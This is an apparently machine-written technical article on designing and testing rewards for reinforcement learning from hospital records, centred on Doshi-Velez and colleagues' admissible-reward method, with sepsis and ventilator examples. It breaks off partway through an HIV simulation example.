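# Finale Doshi-Velez on reward specification and admissible rewards in clinical batch reinforcement learning

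## Early attempts to write a reward for treatment learned from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions in which each choice affects what is possible later. Applied to hospital records, it can produce a treatment policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each condition a patient may be in. The policy is trained to maximise the long-run total of a reward, which is a number given to each step of treatment. Hospital records don't include this number, so someone has to write a reward or infer one from what clinicians did. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard University who works on interpretable machine learning and health, has tried both with co-authors. In 2019–2020, she, Niranjani Prasad and Barbara Engelhardt proposed a test for which rewards the records can support.

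Much of the work before that proposal concerned sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Clinicians treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* that there is little clinical consensus about when and how to use either. Practice varies, and researchers hoped to learn from the variation.

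### One patient as a decision problem

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) describes an intensive care patient with sepsis every four hours by 48 numbers, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. These numbers make up the state. The action is the doses of two drugs for that four-hour window. Each drug has five levels (none, plus four bands taken from the doses in the records), which makes 25 possible actions. A policy maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Researchers call the policy that clinicians followed in the past the behaviour policy.

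After each action comes a reward $r_t$. The patient's return is the discounted total

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward is +100 for survival, and it arrives after 13 four-hour windows. With $\gamma=0.95$ it is worth about 51 at the start of the stay; with $\gamma=0.99$, about 88. The value of a policy is the return to expect from it on average.

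Many of these studies learn an action value, written $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum can run over actions that no clinician ever took with a patient like this one. Software that learns a video game can try such an action and find out that the estimate was too high. Batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, works from a fixed set of past records with no chance to try anything, so the overestimate survives and the policy may favour the treatment because of it. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treat this as a central difficulty of learning from medical records.

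### Judging a new policy from old records

Nobody wants to test an unproven policy on patients. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate how well it would do from records that another policy produced. The most common approach, importance sampling, reweights past patients by how likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions. For $N$ patients with returns $R_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

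where $\pi_e$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy.

The product causes the trouble. Suppose 125 patients each face three decisions about a vasopressor. Clinicians gave the drug 20% of the time and the new policy would give it 80% of the time. Each dose that a patient received multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each decision to withhold multiplies it by 0.25. On average the patients divide like this:

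| Doses received | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 64 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 38.4% |
| 1 | 48 | 0.25 | 9.6% |
| 0 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.8% |

One patient has half the total weight, so the evaluation of the policy depends largely on whether that patient lived or died. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would be about as informative as the reweighted records. A standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives an effective sample size of 3.6 for these 125 patients.

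In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson, Doshi-Velez and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from hospital records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had any weight in the evaluation. The paper calls this count the effective sample size, but it overstates how much data is usable because it ignores how unequal the 25 weights are. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action left only 167 patients with any weight. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour windows against 13 for the whole group.

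Such a filter can produce absurd results. Under one of the estimators the guide tests, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy, because the estimate included only patients who had needed neither treatment. Another estimate, from a learned model of the patients, seemed too high. It valued the learned policy at around 70 on a scale where saving every patient would be worth about 50, which could be right only if the policy prevented every death and also made stays much shorter.

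A reward is sparse if it is zero at nearly every step, as when the only signal is survival. Sparse rewards make learning harder because a dozen or more decisions share one outcome, and it is unclear which of them led to it. They also make evaluation harder, because a patient's outcome can be used to judge a new policy only if the whole sequence of treatments matches that policy. If the reward arrives early, only the early decisions have to match. In the example above, a reward that followed the first decision would give an effective sample size of about 38 instead of 3.6. Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis with diabetes, where a reward can be given at every step that the patient's glucose stays in range.

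### Three rewards for sepsis

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used a sparse reward of +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. Survival is a reasonable goal, but this reward ignores length of stay and cost, which Riachi and colleagues mention, as well as the condition of the survivors. A patient who leaves with permanent organ damage gets the same +100 as one who recovers fully. Riachi and colleagues judge that binary rewards like this are less prone to error than more elaborate ones but make learning slower and evaluation noisier. To deal with the noise, Komorowski and colleagues learned 500 policies, each from a different grouping of patients into states, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

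Raghu and colleagues added a signal at every step. They used lactate, which rises when tissue is short of oxygen, and the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which summarises how far a patient's organs are failing. Between the first step and the last, the reward is

$$r=-0.025\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above }0]-0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA}-2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate}),$$

with +15 at the end for survival and −15 for death. The weights look innocuous and carry strong judgments. A one-unit rise in lactate costs about 1.5, some twelve times as much as a one-point rise in SOFA. Raghu and colleagues chose the weights so that the intermediate rewards would not eclipse the final one, yet ten such rises in lactate would, before discounting, cost as much as dying. They also describe the reward as penalising high SOFA scores, although the formula charges the same 0.025 for a score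 stuck at 2 as for a score stuck at 20.

The clinical definition of SOFA bases the cardiovascular part of the score on vasopressor dose. Starting the drug can therefore raise the score and lower a reward built from it, even when the patient's condition has not worsened. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this dependence on dose but still builds its sepsis reward from SOFA.

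The reward of Peng and colleagues, whose co-authors include Doshi-Velez, is the change in predicted mortality. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability of death $f(o)$ from the patient's current measurements $o$, and rewarded each fall in the log-odds of that probability:

$$r=\log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)}-\log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}.$$

(This follows their description in words; the printed equation has an extra factor of $f(o')$.) A patient whose predicted risk drops from 20% to 10% earns about 0.8. Ignoring discounting, the rewards add up to the log-odds at the start minus the log-odds at the end. The total doesn't depend on whether the patient actually dies, so a patient who dies after a reassuring last set of measurements scores the same as one who survives with them. The predictor was right 73.1% of the time on test data. Riachi and colleagues add that the predicted risk assumes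 the care clinicians usually give, so it may be wrong for patients under a different policy.

Peng and colleagues say they accepted this because they could not reliably evaluate policies with mortality as the objective. They chose a reward partly for what the records could evaluate, an idea close to the one that the 2019–2020 proposal later made a formal condition. This choice did not make the policies trustworthy. Their combined policy had an estimated value of 5.03 or 5.72, depending on a technical choice in the estimator, against 3.76 for the physicians, but on some resampled versions of the test data it scored worse than the policies it was meant to improve on. One of its two components, a deep-learning policy, chose the maximum dose of both drugs 3.8 times as often as physicians did.

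Without further knowledge of how patients respond, adding intermediate rewards to the original reward is certain to leave the best policy unchanged only if the added rewards have the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Riachi and colleagues observe that neither Raghu's reward nor Peng's meets this condition. A policy that is best under either may not be best for survival.

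### When the reward and the goal differ

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the written reward and what its designer wants. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a *Nature Medicine* comment also co-written by Doshi-Velez, gives the clinical example of a reward based only on reaching blood pressure targets. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so a policy can earn that reward by giving excessive doses that harm the patient in the long run. Riachi and colleagues imagine a subtler case, in which a policy also decides which tests to order. If bad results lower the reward, the policy may learn to avoid blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection.

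The same reward can lead to sensible or bad treatment recommendations, depending on the available actions and the patients in the records, so it can be hard to tell whether the reward is at fault. Raghu's sepsis policy recommended lower doses than physicians gave the sickest patients, and Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on it for those patients. The SOFA terms in its reward were not necessarily the cause, since the 2018 guide reports the same tendency with a reward that depended only on survival. Nearly all very sick patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held no comparable untreated patients, so the untried option looked better. In another experiment from the guide, the only available action was to put the patient on a ventilator, and the policy did so noticeably more often than clinicians. The excess disappeared once fluids and vasopressors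 were also available.

Based on such cases, the 2018 guide advises researchers to examine the distribution of importance weights, restrict policies to actions that clinicians took often enough to evaluate, and stay close to existing practice. It recommends involving clinicians in choosing the reward, particularly to judge whether a short-term goal such as normal vital signs leads to a long-term one such as survival. The guide also questions a popular informal check. Raghu and colleagues had plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose, and found the fewest deaths among moderately ill patients where the gap was zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a random policy and for a policy of never treating, and got much the same curve.

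The 2019 guidelines present the advice as questions for readers of such studies: whether the software had all the variables that influenced clinicians' decisions, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. Reward design is part of the last question. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

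Survival is the right goal, but it can barely be evaluated from the records. A reward based on blood pressure gives a signal at every step but may encourage harmful treatment. Asking clinicians helps, but they may leave out aims that seem too obvious to mention. An intensivist might say that a vasopressor is meant to raise blood pressure without adding that the dose should stay low.

### Inferring the reward from clinicians

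That last example comes from Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's 2020 study, *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, which instead uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Clinicians may be unable to list everything they care about, but their decisions may reveal it. Yu, Liu and Zhao's *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2019) applied the method to ventilators and sedation for the same reason, that medical records contain no explicit reward.

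A year before the hypotension study, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, had worked on a technical obstacle. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, $r(s,a)=w^\top\phi(s,a)$. Then the value of a policy is $w^\top\mu^\pi$, where

$$\mu^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

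are its feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that the policy is expected to accumulate. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert's totals score better than those of every candidate policy so far. It then finds the best policy for those weights, computes that policy's totals, and repeats. Computing the totals normally means running the candidate policy in a simulator, and there is no accurate simulator of a patient with sepsis.

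Lee and colleagues estimate the totals from the records alone. A neural network learns them step by step, as in the equation for $Q$ above, but with a vector of features in place of the single reward. The total from the current state is the current features plus the discounted total from the next state. Because every training example comes from the clinicians' decisions, there may be almost no relevant records for a candidate policy that acts very differently, and the resulting errors then distort the next estimate of the weights. The search therefore has to start from a policy close to the clinicians'. A separate network, trained first to predict the clinician's action and the patient's next state, supplies both this starting policy and the features.

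They tested the method on three standard control problems: Mountain Car (drive an underpowered car out of a valley), Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm). An expert policy trained in the simulator provided 1 to 1,000 demonstration episodes, and the method had no further access to the simulator. It outperformed two earlier batch algorithms on every task with every amount of data, and came close to the expert's performance with about a tenth of the data.

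For sepsis, Lee and colleagues used records of 17,898 patients and five levels of vasopressor dose. The policy from the inferred reward chose the same level as the clinicians 79% of the time, against 39% and 36% for the earlier algorithms and 20% for random choice. However, all three algorithms started from a policy that only imitates clinicians and already matched 80% of their decisions. The new method's reward preserved that agreement, while the earlier algorithms' rewards did not, but the method did not converge without this starting policy. Lee and colleagues also did not compare against a rule of never giving vasopressors, which might match many decisions because physicians seldom prescribe them except to the sickest patients.

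The inferred reward penalised inaction and favoured a high dose when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or platelet count was low. Clinical experts found this sensible, but it is also rather close to a description of what clinicians do. A reward for giving a vasopressor when blood pressure is low reproduces that practice without specifying what the treatment is meant to achieve.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez addressed this by separating out a part of the reward that depends only on the patient's state. They studied the treatment of low blood pressure in 16,502 intensive-care patients, using half-hour time steps. Their method trains a network to distinguish clinicians' decisions from those of the current policy, and adjusts the reward until the two are hard to tell apart. To estimate what would happen under the current policy, it uses the next state of similar patients in the records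 who received the same treatment. Intensivists told the researchers that they think in ranges, such as acceptable or worrying, so one version of the reward sorts five measurements into low, medium and high. Of the 243 possible combinations, about 73 had a non-negligible reward.

The readable reward matched 64.43% of clinicians' decisions, compared with 71.08% for an unrestricted reward and 73.69% for the imitation policy at the start, but an intensivist could check it. He agreed with the high rewards for good blood pressure and urine output. The lower blood pressure boundary, around 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it might be a level that clinicians act early to avoid. Some middling rewards made less sense to him. The model sometimes prioritized creatinine, a marker of kidney function, over blood pressure, though neither drug can do much about creatinine. One intensivist's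 review is weak evidence that a reward is right, but it did find specific faults, which a matching percentage cannot do.

All of this assumes that clinicians act nearly optimally under some reward. If they do not, the inferred reward includes their mistakes, and a policy trained on it is unlikely to improve on them. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* adds a related assumption, that clinicians' behaviour reflects one coherent reward, although records mix the decisions of many people. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, a later study by Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), including Doshi-Velez, relaxed the first assumption. They inferred a reward from all the records, discarded the half of the cases whose treatment fell furthest short of it, and inferred the reward again. This can remove errors made by a minority of clinicians, but an error that most clinicians share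 would shape the first reward and so remain after the filtering.

Even if clinicians acted perfectly, many different rewards would fit their behaviour. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does adding 1 at each step, provided that treatment does not affect the length of the stay. If every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal. Yu and colleagues inferred seven weights for their ventilation and sedation reward and compared the result with setting all seven equal. Riachi and colleagues report that, although the weights were very different, the resulting policies matched clinicians' ventilator decisions 99.6% and 99.7% of the time, and their sedation decisions 54.2% and 53.5% of the time. They suggest that the parts of the reward move together, since a failed attempt to take a patient off the ventilator both disturbs the vital signs and adds hours of ventilation, so weight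 on one can stand in for weight on the other. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez call rewards "inherently non-identifiable", so from the many that fit, they choose one that a clinician can read.

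## How admissible rewards are defined and found

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020) start from a reward that a designer has already written, instead of inferring one from clinicians' decisions. They check whether the records can support that reward and, if not, look for the closest one that the records can support.

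Earlier work on safe learning from records took the reward as given and applied caution only to the choice of policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user sets a minimum performance and a confidence level. The algorithm returns a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its value clears the minimum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) copies the existing policy wherever the records contain too few examples of an action. Either method may fail to improve on the existing policy, possibly because the reward, such as survival alone, is hard to evaluate. Prasad and colleagues therefore ask which rewards allow confident improvement.

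If a designer's reward leads to a policy that treats patients very differently from how clinicians do, the designer either wanted to change practice or left something out. Prasad and colleagues think an omission is more likely, because the records come from experts whose policies are biased but reasonable. The reward based only on blood pressure fits this account, since it leaves out the harm from high doses.

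The argument is weaker where clinical practice is itself flawed. Prasad and colleagues apply their method to weaning patients from mechanical ventilators, and they note that clinicians tend to be overcautious and keep patients in intensive care too long. A good reward for weaning should therefore favour some departure from recorded practice. They allow for this with a tolerance that the designer can widen when the experts seem badly biased, but the designer has to judge that bias without help from the method.

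### Two earlier treatments of an unreliable reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets that it might meet lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free training environment, so the written reward carries no information about lava. Given written weights $\tilde w$ and a training environment $\tilde M$, the probability that the true weights are $w$ is

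$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature total of the behaviour the written reward produces in training, $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$. The divisor $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, the formula would favour weights that give every behaviour a high reward.

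The robot then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. In simulated grids, this kept it off lava that it would have crossed if it had followed the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would also keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold.

Later methods use different evidence about the intended reward or guard differently against errors in the written one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several written rewards, one for each training environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy for the worst case among all rewards that have a set correlation with the written one.

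Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, do without probabilities. They assume that an expert's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value under the true reward. If $\mu_E$ holds the expert's feature expectations, the true weights must satisfy

$$w^\top\mu_E\ \ge\ w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\quad\text{for the feature expectations }\mu\text{ of every policy.}$$

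They call such rewards consistent, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. Suppose an expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while an alternative is worth 90 under both. With $\varepsilon=25$, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, and the method picks the alternative because it never earns less than 90. Adding experts can make the policy less cautious. When Huang and colleagues added two regions of unknown reward to the Cartpole task, a policy learned from one expert avoided both. After they added a second expert who had travelled through one of the regions, the policy used that region.

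Prasad and colleagues adopt the set of consistent rewards but use it to check a single proposed reward. They also have no simulator and cannot assume that the experts are nearly optimal.

### The consistency test and the evaluability test

As in Lee and colleagues' method, the reward is $w^\top\phi$ and a policy with feature expectations $\mu$ has the value $w^\top\mu$. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1. For the clinicians, averaging over the records gives $\mu_b$. For a new policy, Prasad and colleagues use per-decision importance sampling:

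$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\rho_t^{(n)}\phi\big(s_t^{(n)}\big),\qquad \rho_t^{(n)}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i^{n}\mid s_i^{n})}{\pi_b(a_i^{n}\mid s_i^{n})}.$$

The weight on each step depends only on the decisions up to that step, so a later disagreement with the clinicians doesn't affect what the patient contributed before it.

To test a reward, the method learns the best policy for it and estimates that policy's feature expectations, $\mu$ from here on. The reward is consistent if

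$$\frac1{\Delta_c}\ \le\ \frac{w^\top\mu_b}{w^\top\mu}\ \le\ \Delta_c,\qquad \Delta_c\ge1,$$

with all values positive. At $\Delta_c=1.8$, the best policy may score up to 1.8 times as much as the clinicians. Prasad and colleagues use a ratio where Huang and colleagues used a difference because estimated values vary widely in size. They bound it on both sides because they want guardrails around past performance, without assuming that the clinicians were nearly optimal. If the method could find the exact best policy and its exact value, the upper limit on the ratio would have no effect, since the best policy under a reward cannot score below the clinicians under the same reward. With patient records both the policy and its value are approximate, so the limit can matter.

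The reward is evaluable if a lower confidence bound on the best policy's value is close enough to the estimate:

$$w^\top\mu_{lb}\ \ge\ (1-\Delta_e)\,w^\top\mu.$$

At $\Delta_e=0.4$ the bound may be up to 40% below the estimate. A reward that passes both tests is admissible. (A preprint by Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, prints the evaluability inequality reversed where it defines the set, although its text states the condition correctly.)

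The lower bound comes from an inequality that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved for independent quantities with a limited range. Let $\bar V$ be the average of $N$ patients' reweighted returns and $s^2$ their sample variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value is no lower than

$$V_{lb}=\bar V-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)},$$

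where $b$ is the largest value that a return can take. An older inequality, Hoeffding's, has the same width however much the returns vary. This one is narrow when they agree. Very unequal importance weights raise the variance and so lower the bound.

To write the bound in terms of $w$, Prasad and colleagues apply it to each feature separately. They subtract the margin of error from a feature's total if its weight is positive and add it if the weight is negative, because a higher total then means a lower value. The result, $\mu_{lb}$, is somewhat pessimistic, since errors in different features could partly cancel.

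Prasad and colleagues leave out the last term of the inequality because they say the threshold $\Delta_e$ absorbs it. That term can be huge. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) computed the full bound from 100,000 simulated runs of Mountain Car. The average reweighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion, and the bound was −129,703. When they capped large returns first, they got a useful bound of 0.154. Prasad and colleagues neither cap the returns nor keep the term, so a reward can pass their evaluability test without the stated confidence of $1-\delta$.

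The search for an admissible reward checks a new policy in every round, and this repeated testing weakens the confidence further. In their work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues warn that checking two policies on the same data can double the chance of wrongly approving one, and they reserve part of the data for a single final check. The evaluability test is therefore better understood as a screen for policies that the records represent poorly than as a guarantee about those that pass.

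### A worked example

Suppose a ventilator reward has two features, time off the ventilator and time with stable vital signs, and the choice is between two new policies. These are their discounted totals, with invented numbers:

| Policy | Time off ventilator | Time stable | Lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 4 | 6 | not needed |
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 for time off ventilator |
| B | 5 | 7 | 4 and 5.5 |

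The thresholds are $\Delta_c=1.8$ and $\Delta_e=0.4$, which the paper uses for its ventilator data.

A designer who cares only about getting patients off the ventilator proposes the weights (1, 0). Policy A is best under this reward, with a value of 9, compared with 5 for B and 4 for the clinicians. The reward fails the consistency test because the consistency ratio is 4/9, or 0.44, below the minimum of 1/1.8, or 0.56. It also fails the evaluability test, which requires a lower bound of at least 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, because A's lower bound is 3.

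With equal weights, (0.5, 0.5), B is best, scoring 6 against 5.5 for A and 5 for the clinicians. The ratio of the clinicians' score to B's is 5/6, or 0.83, which is high enough for the reward to be consistent. B's lower bound is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 4.75, above the required 3.6, so the reward is admissible. A designer who set $\Delta_e$ at 0.2 would require a lower bound of 4.8 and reject the reward.

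### The search for the nearest admissible reward

Nobody can list the admissible rewards directly, because there are infinitely many policies to compare. Prasad and colleagues use a separation oracle, a procedure that either accepts a proposed set of weights or returns a dividing line with the proposal on one side and, in principle, every admissible reward on the other. Here the oracle learns the best policy for the proposed weights and applies the two tests. When a reward fails because its best policy scores too far above the clinicians, the line is

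$$w^\top(\mu-\Delta_c\,\mu_b)\le0.$$

For the weights (1, 0) in the example, this becomes $1.8w_1-8.8w_2\le0$. If both weights are positive and add up to 1, $w_1$ can be at most 0.83. Above that, policy A would always outperform the clinicians by more than a factor of 1.8.

The search adapts an algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader, which Huang and colleagues had used for their own problem. Each round has three steps:

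1. Add up the weights from earlier rounds, add random noise, and learn the best policy for the resulting reward.
2. Estimate the policy's feature expectations, add noise to them as well, and work out the constraints that the two tests impose.
3. Find the weights that satisfy these constraints and are closest to the designer's original ones.

The final weights are the average over all rounds, and the final policy is a random mixture of the policies learned along the way.

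In the worked example, an ideal search starting from (1, 0) would end near (0.55, 0.45). Whenever the first weight exceeds 5/9, the best policy is A, which fails the evaluability test. B becomes the best policy just below 5/9 and passes both tests. The designer would get a reward that still favours time off the ventilator as far as the records allow, but gives nearly as much weight to stability.

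Huang and colleagues proved that, after $T$ rounds, their search comes within a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ of the best worst-case value. Their proof treats the search as a game in which an opponent picks the worst consistent reward in every round. Prasad and colleagues instead pick the reward nearest to the designer's, so the proof no longer applies, and they don't provide another.

### What the formulas leave open

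The formulas imply three further limits that Prasad and colleagues do not discuss in this form. They concern what the consistency test compares, where the scale of values starts, and whether the admissible rewards form a convex set (one that contains every weighted average of its members).

**Policies with similar values can treat patients differently.** The preprint's abstract described policies that do not diverge too far from "past behaviour". The 2020 abstract more accurately says they do not deviate too far "in performance". With the weights (0.7, 0.3), A scores 6.9 and the clinicians 4.6, a ratio of 0.67. The reward is therefore consistent, although A's patients spend over twice as long off the ventilator and have a third of the stable time. The comparison also uses the reward being tested. If that reward leaves out the harm from high doses, so does the consistency test, and a policy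 that overdoses patients could pass as long as its blood pressure results were only moderately better than the clinicians'.

The evaluability test is more sensitive to the treatments themselves, because importance weights depend on the actions. It would reject A here because it requires a lower bound of 4.14, and A's could be at most 2.7 even if its time with stable vital signs were known exactly. But a harmful treatment that many clinicians gave would be easy to evaluate. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that when clinicians differ a lot, the records may support evaluating policies far from the average clinician's.

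A designer could instead specify which actions are unacceptable in which states. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study how to modify a reward as little as possible so that every nearly optimal deterministic policy avoids those actions. Even finding an approximately optimal modification is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

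Adding a constant to every policy's value can make a rejected reward admissible without new evidence. If every value rises by 5 for reasons unrelated to treatment, the best policy stays the same. But under the weights (1, 0), A's consistency ratio rises from 4/9 to 9/14, or 0.64, and A now passes the consistency test. It narrowly fails the evaluability test, with a lower bound of 8 against a required 8.4. If the constant is 6 or more, A passes both tests and the reward becomes admissible.

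The ratio makes sense only for positive values, so Prasad and colleagues add a constant to ensure them. In a demonstration on a two-dimensional map, they give every state an extra feature with the value 14. A different constant could have admitted different rewards at the same threshold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already encountered a related problem, in which adding a constant to every feature leaves their probabilities for the true reward unchanged but alters their cautious planning. They concluded that rewards need a reference point. Huang and colleagues used the difference $w^\top\mu-w^\top\mu_b$, which has a built-in reference point because a constant added to both values cancels. The difference still depends on the units of the features, so the designer would have to choose the allowed gap separately for each problem.

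The evaluable rewards need not form a convex set, although the paper's Proposition 2 states that they do if the method can find exact best policies. The proposition relies on the evaluability condition being linear in $w$. But that condition concerns only the best policy for $w$, which determines $\mu$ and $\mu_{lb}$ and changes as $w$ changes. The consistency condition avoids this problem when the best policies are exact. If the best policy does not beat the clinicians by more than $\Delta_c$, no policy does, so the same constraints apply to every $w$.

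Three invented policies show what can go wrong:

| Policy | Feature totals | Lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 and 1 | 8 and 0.5 |
| D | 1 and 10 | 0.5 and 8 |
| E | 7 and 7 | 2 and 2 |

The weights (1, 0) select C, whose lower bound of 8 exceeds the required 6. The weights (0, 1) select D, which passes in the same way. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), selects E, a policy that clinicians rarely followed, and its lower bound of 2 falls short of the required 4.2. If the clinicians' own totals are 6 and 6, all three rewards are consistent, so the admissible set has the same gap at the midpoint. The preprint's wording, which applies the condition to all policies, would make the set convex once the direction of the inequality is corrected. It would also exclude almost every reward, since there is nearly always some policy that can't be evaluated from the records.

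None of this affects the test of a single reward, which only requires learning one policy and checking the inequalities. The search, however, can exclude admissible rewards. Suppose it tries (0.7, 0.3) in the earlier ventilator example. A is the best policy but fails the evaluability test, so the oracle returns a line based on A's totals and bounds. Whatever A's second lower bound is, that line also excludes (0.5, 0.5), which is admissible because it selects B.

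Prasad and colleagues concede that the accepted rewards may not form a convex set when the method can only approximate the best policy, as is always the case with patient records. They take this point from Huang and colleagues, who describe two neighbouring rewards that pass because the solver fell slightly short of the best policy, while the reward halfway between them fails because the solver happened to do better there. Huang and colleagues still prove an approximate guarantee, since every reward they accept lies in a slightly enlarged convex set. That proof doesn't cover the gap between C and D, because the gap would remain even with a perfect solver.

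Averaging the weights at the end adds another risk, because the average of two admissible rewards can be inadmissible, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Applying both tests to the final weights would detect this, but the designer would then have to start another search or use a reward from an earlier round that had passed.

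## What the method did on simulated tasks and ventilator data

In a simulation, researchers define the true reward, so they can check whether the admissible rewards resemble it. Prasad and colleagues tried their method on four simulated tasks before applying it to records of patients on ventilators, for whom nobody knows the true reward.

### A map, a car and a two-link arm

In the simplest task, the aim is to reach the top right corner of a two-dimensional map, and the true reward gives the two coordinates equal weight. Prasad and colleagues trained a policy on this reward and recorded 1,000 runs in which the policy sometimes moved left regardless of its training. About half of the candidate rewards passed the consistency test at a very loose threshold, $\Delta_c=17$. Only the true reward passed at $\Delta_c=3$, and only the true reward passed the evaluability test at $\Delta_e=0.1$.

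At looser settings, the evaluability test favored rewards for moving left over rewards for moving down. The runs included many mistaken moves to the left and hardly any moves down, so the policies from rewards for moving left had tighter confidence bounds. When an expert often makes the same mistake, the records provide plenty of evidence about policies that also make it.

For Mountain Car and Acrobot, the expert policy learned from a reward of −1 at every step until it reached the goal. Prasad and colleagues again recorded 1,000 runs, with some randomness so that the expert sometimes took an action it rated as worse. Each candidate reward had three features. In Mountain Car these were the car's position, its velocity and whether it had reached the goal. In Acrobot they were the angle and speed of the first link and whether the arm had reached the target height.

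Most of the rewards that passed both tests gave positive weight to reaching the goal. When Prasad and colleagues tightened the thresholds until only three rewards were left for each task, some of those were odd. One Mountain Car reward, (0.4, −0.4, 0.2), penalises forward velocity and gives the goal the smallest weight in magnitude. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the velocity penalty helps because the underpowered car has to reverse before it can climb out. One Acrobot reward, (−0.8, −0.2, 0), ignores the goal and mainly rewards swinging the first link away from its resting position. Such rewards may well produce good policies, but a designer could not infer the task's aim from them.

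### Repairing a reward for HIV treatment

The fourth task uses a mathematical model of patients with HIV. At each step the policy gives no treatment, one of two drugs, or both. The true reward is

$$R=-0.1V+10^3E-2\cdot10^4(0.7d_1)^2-2\cdot10^3(0.3d_2)^2,$$

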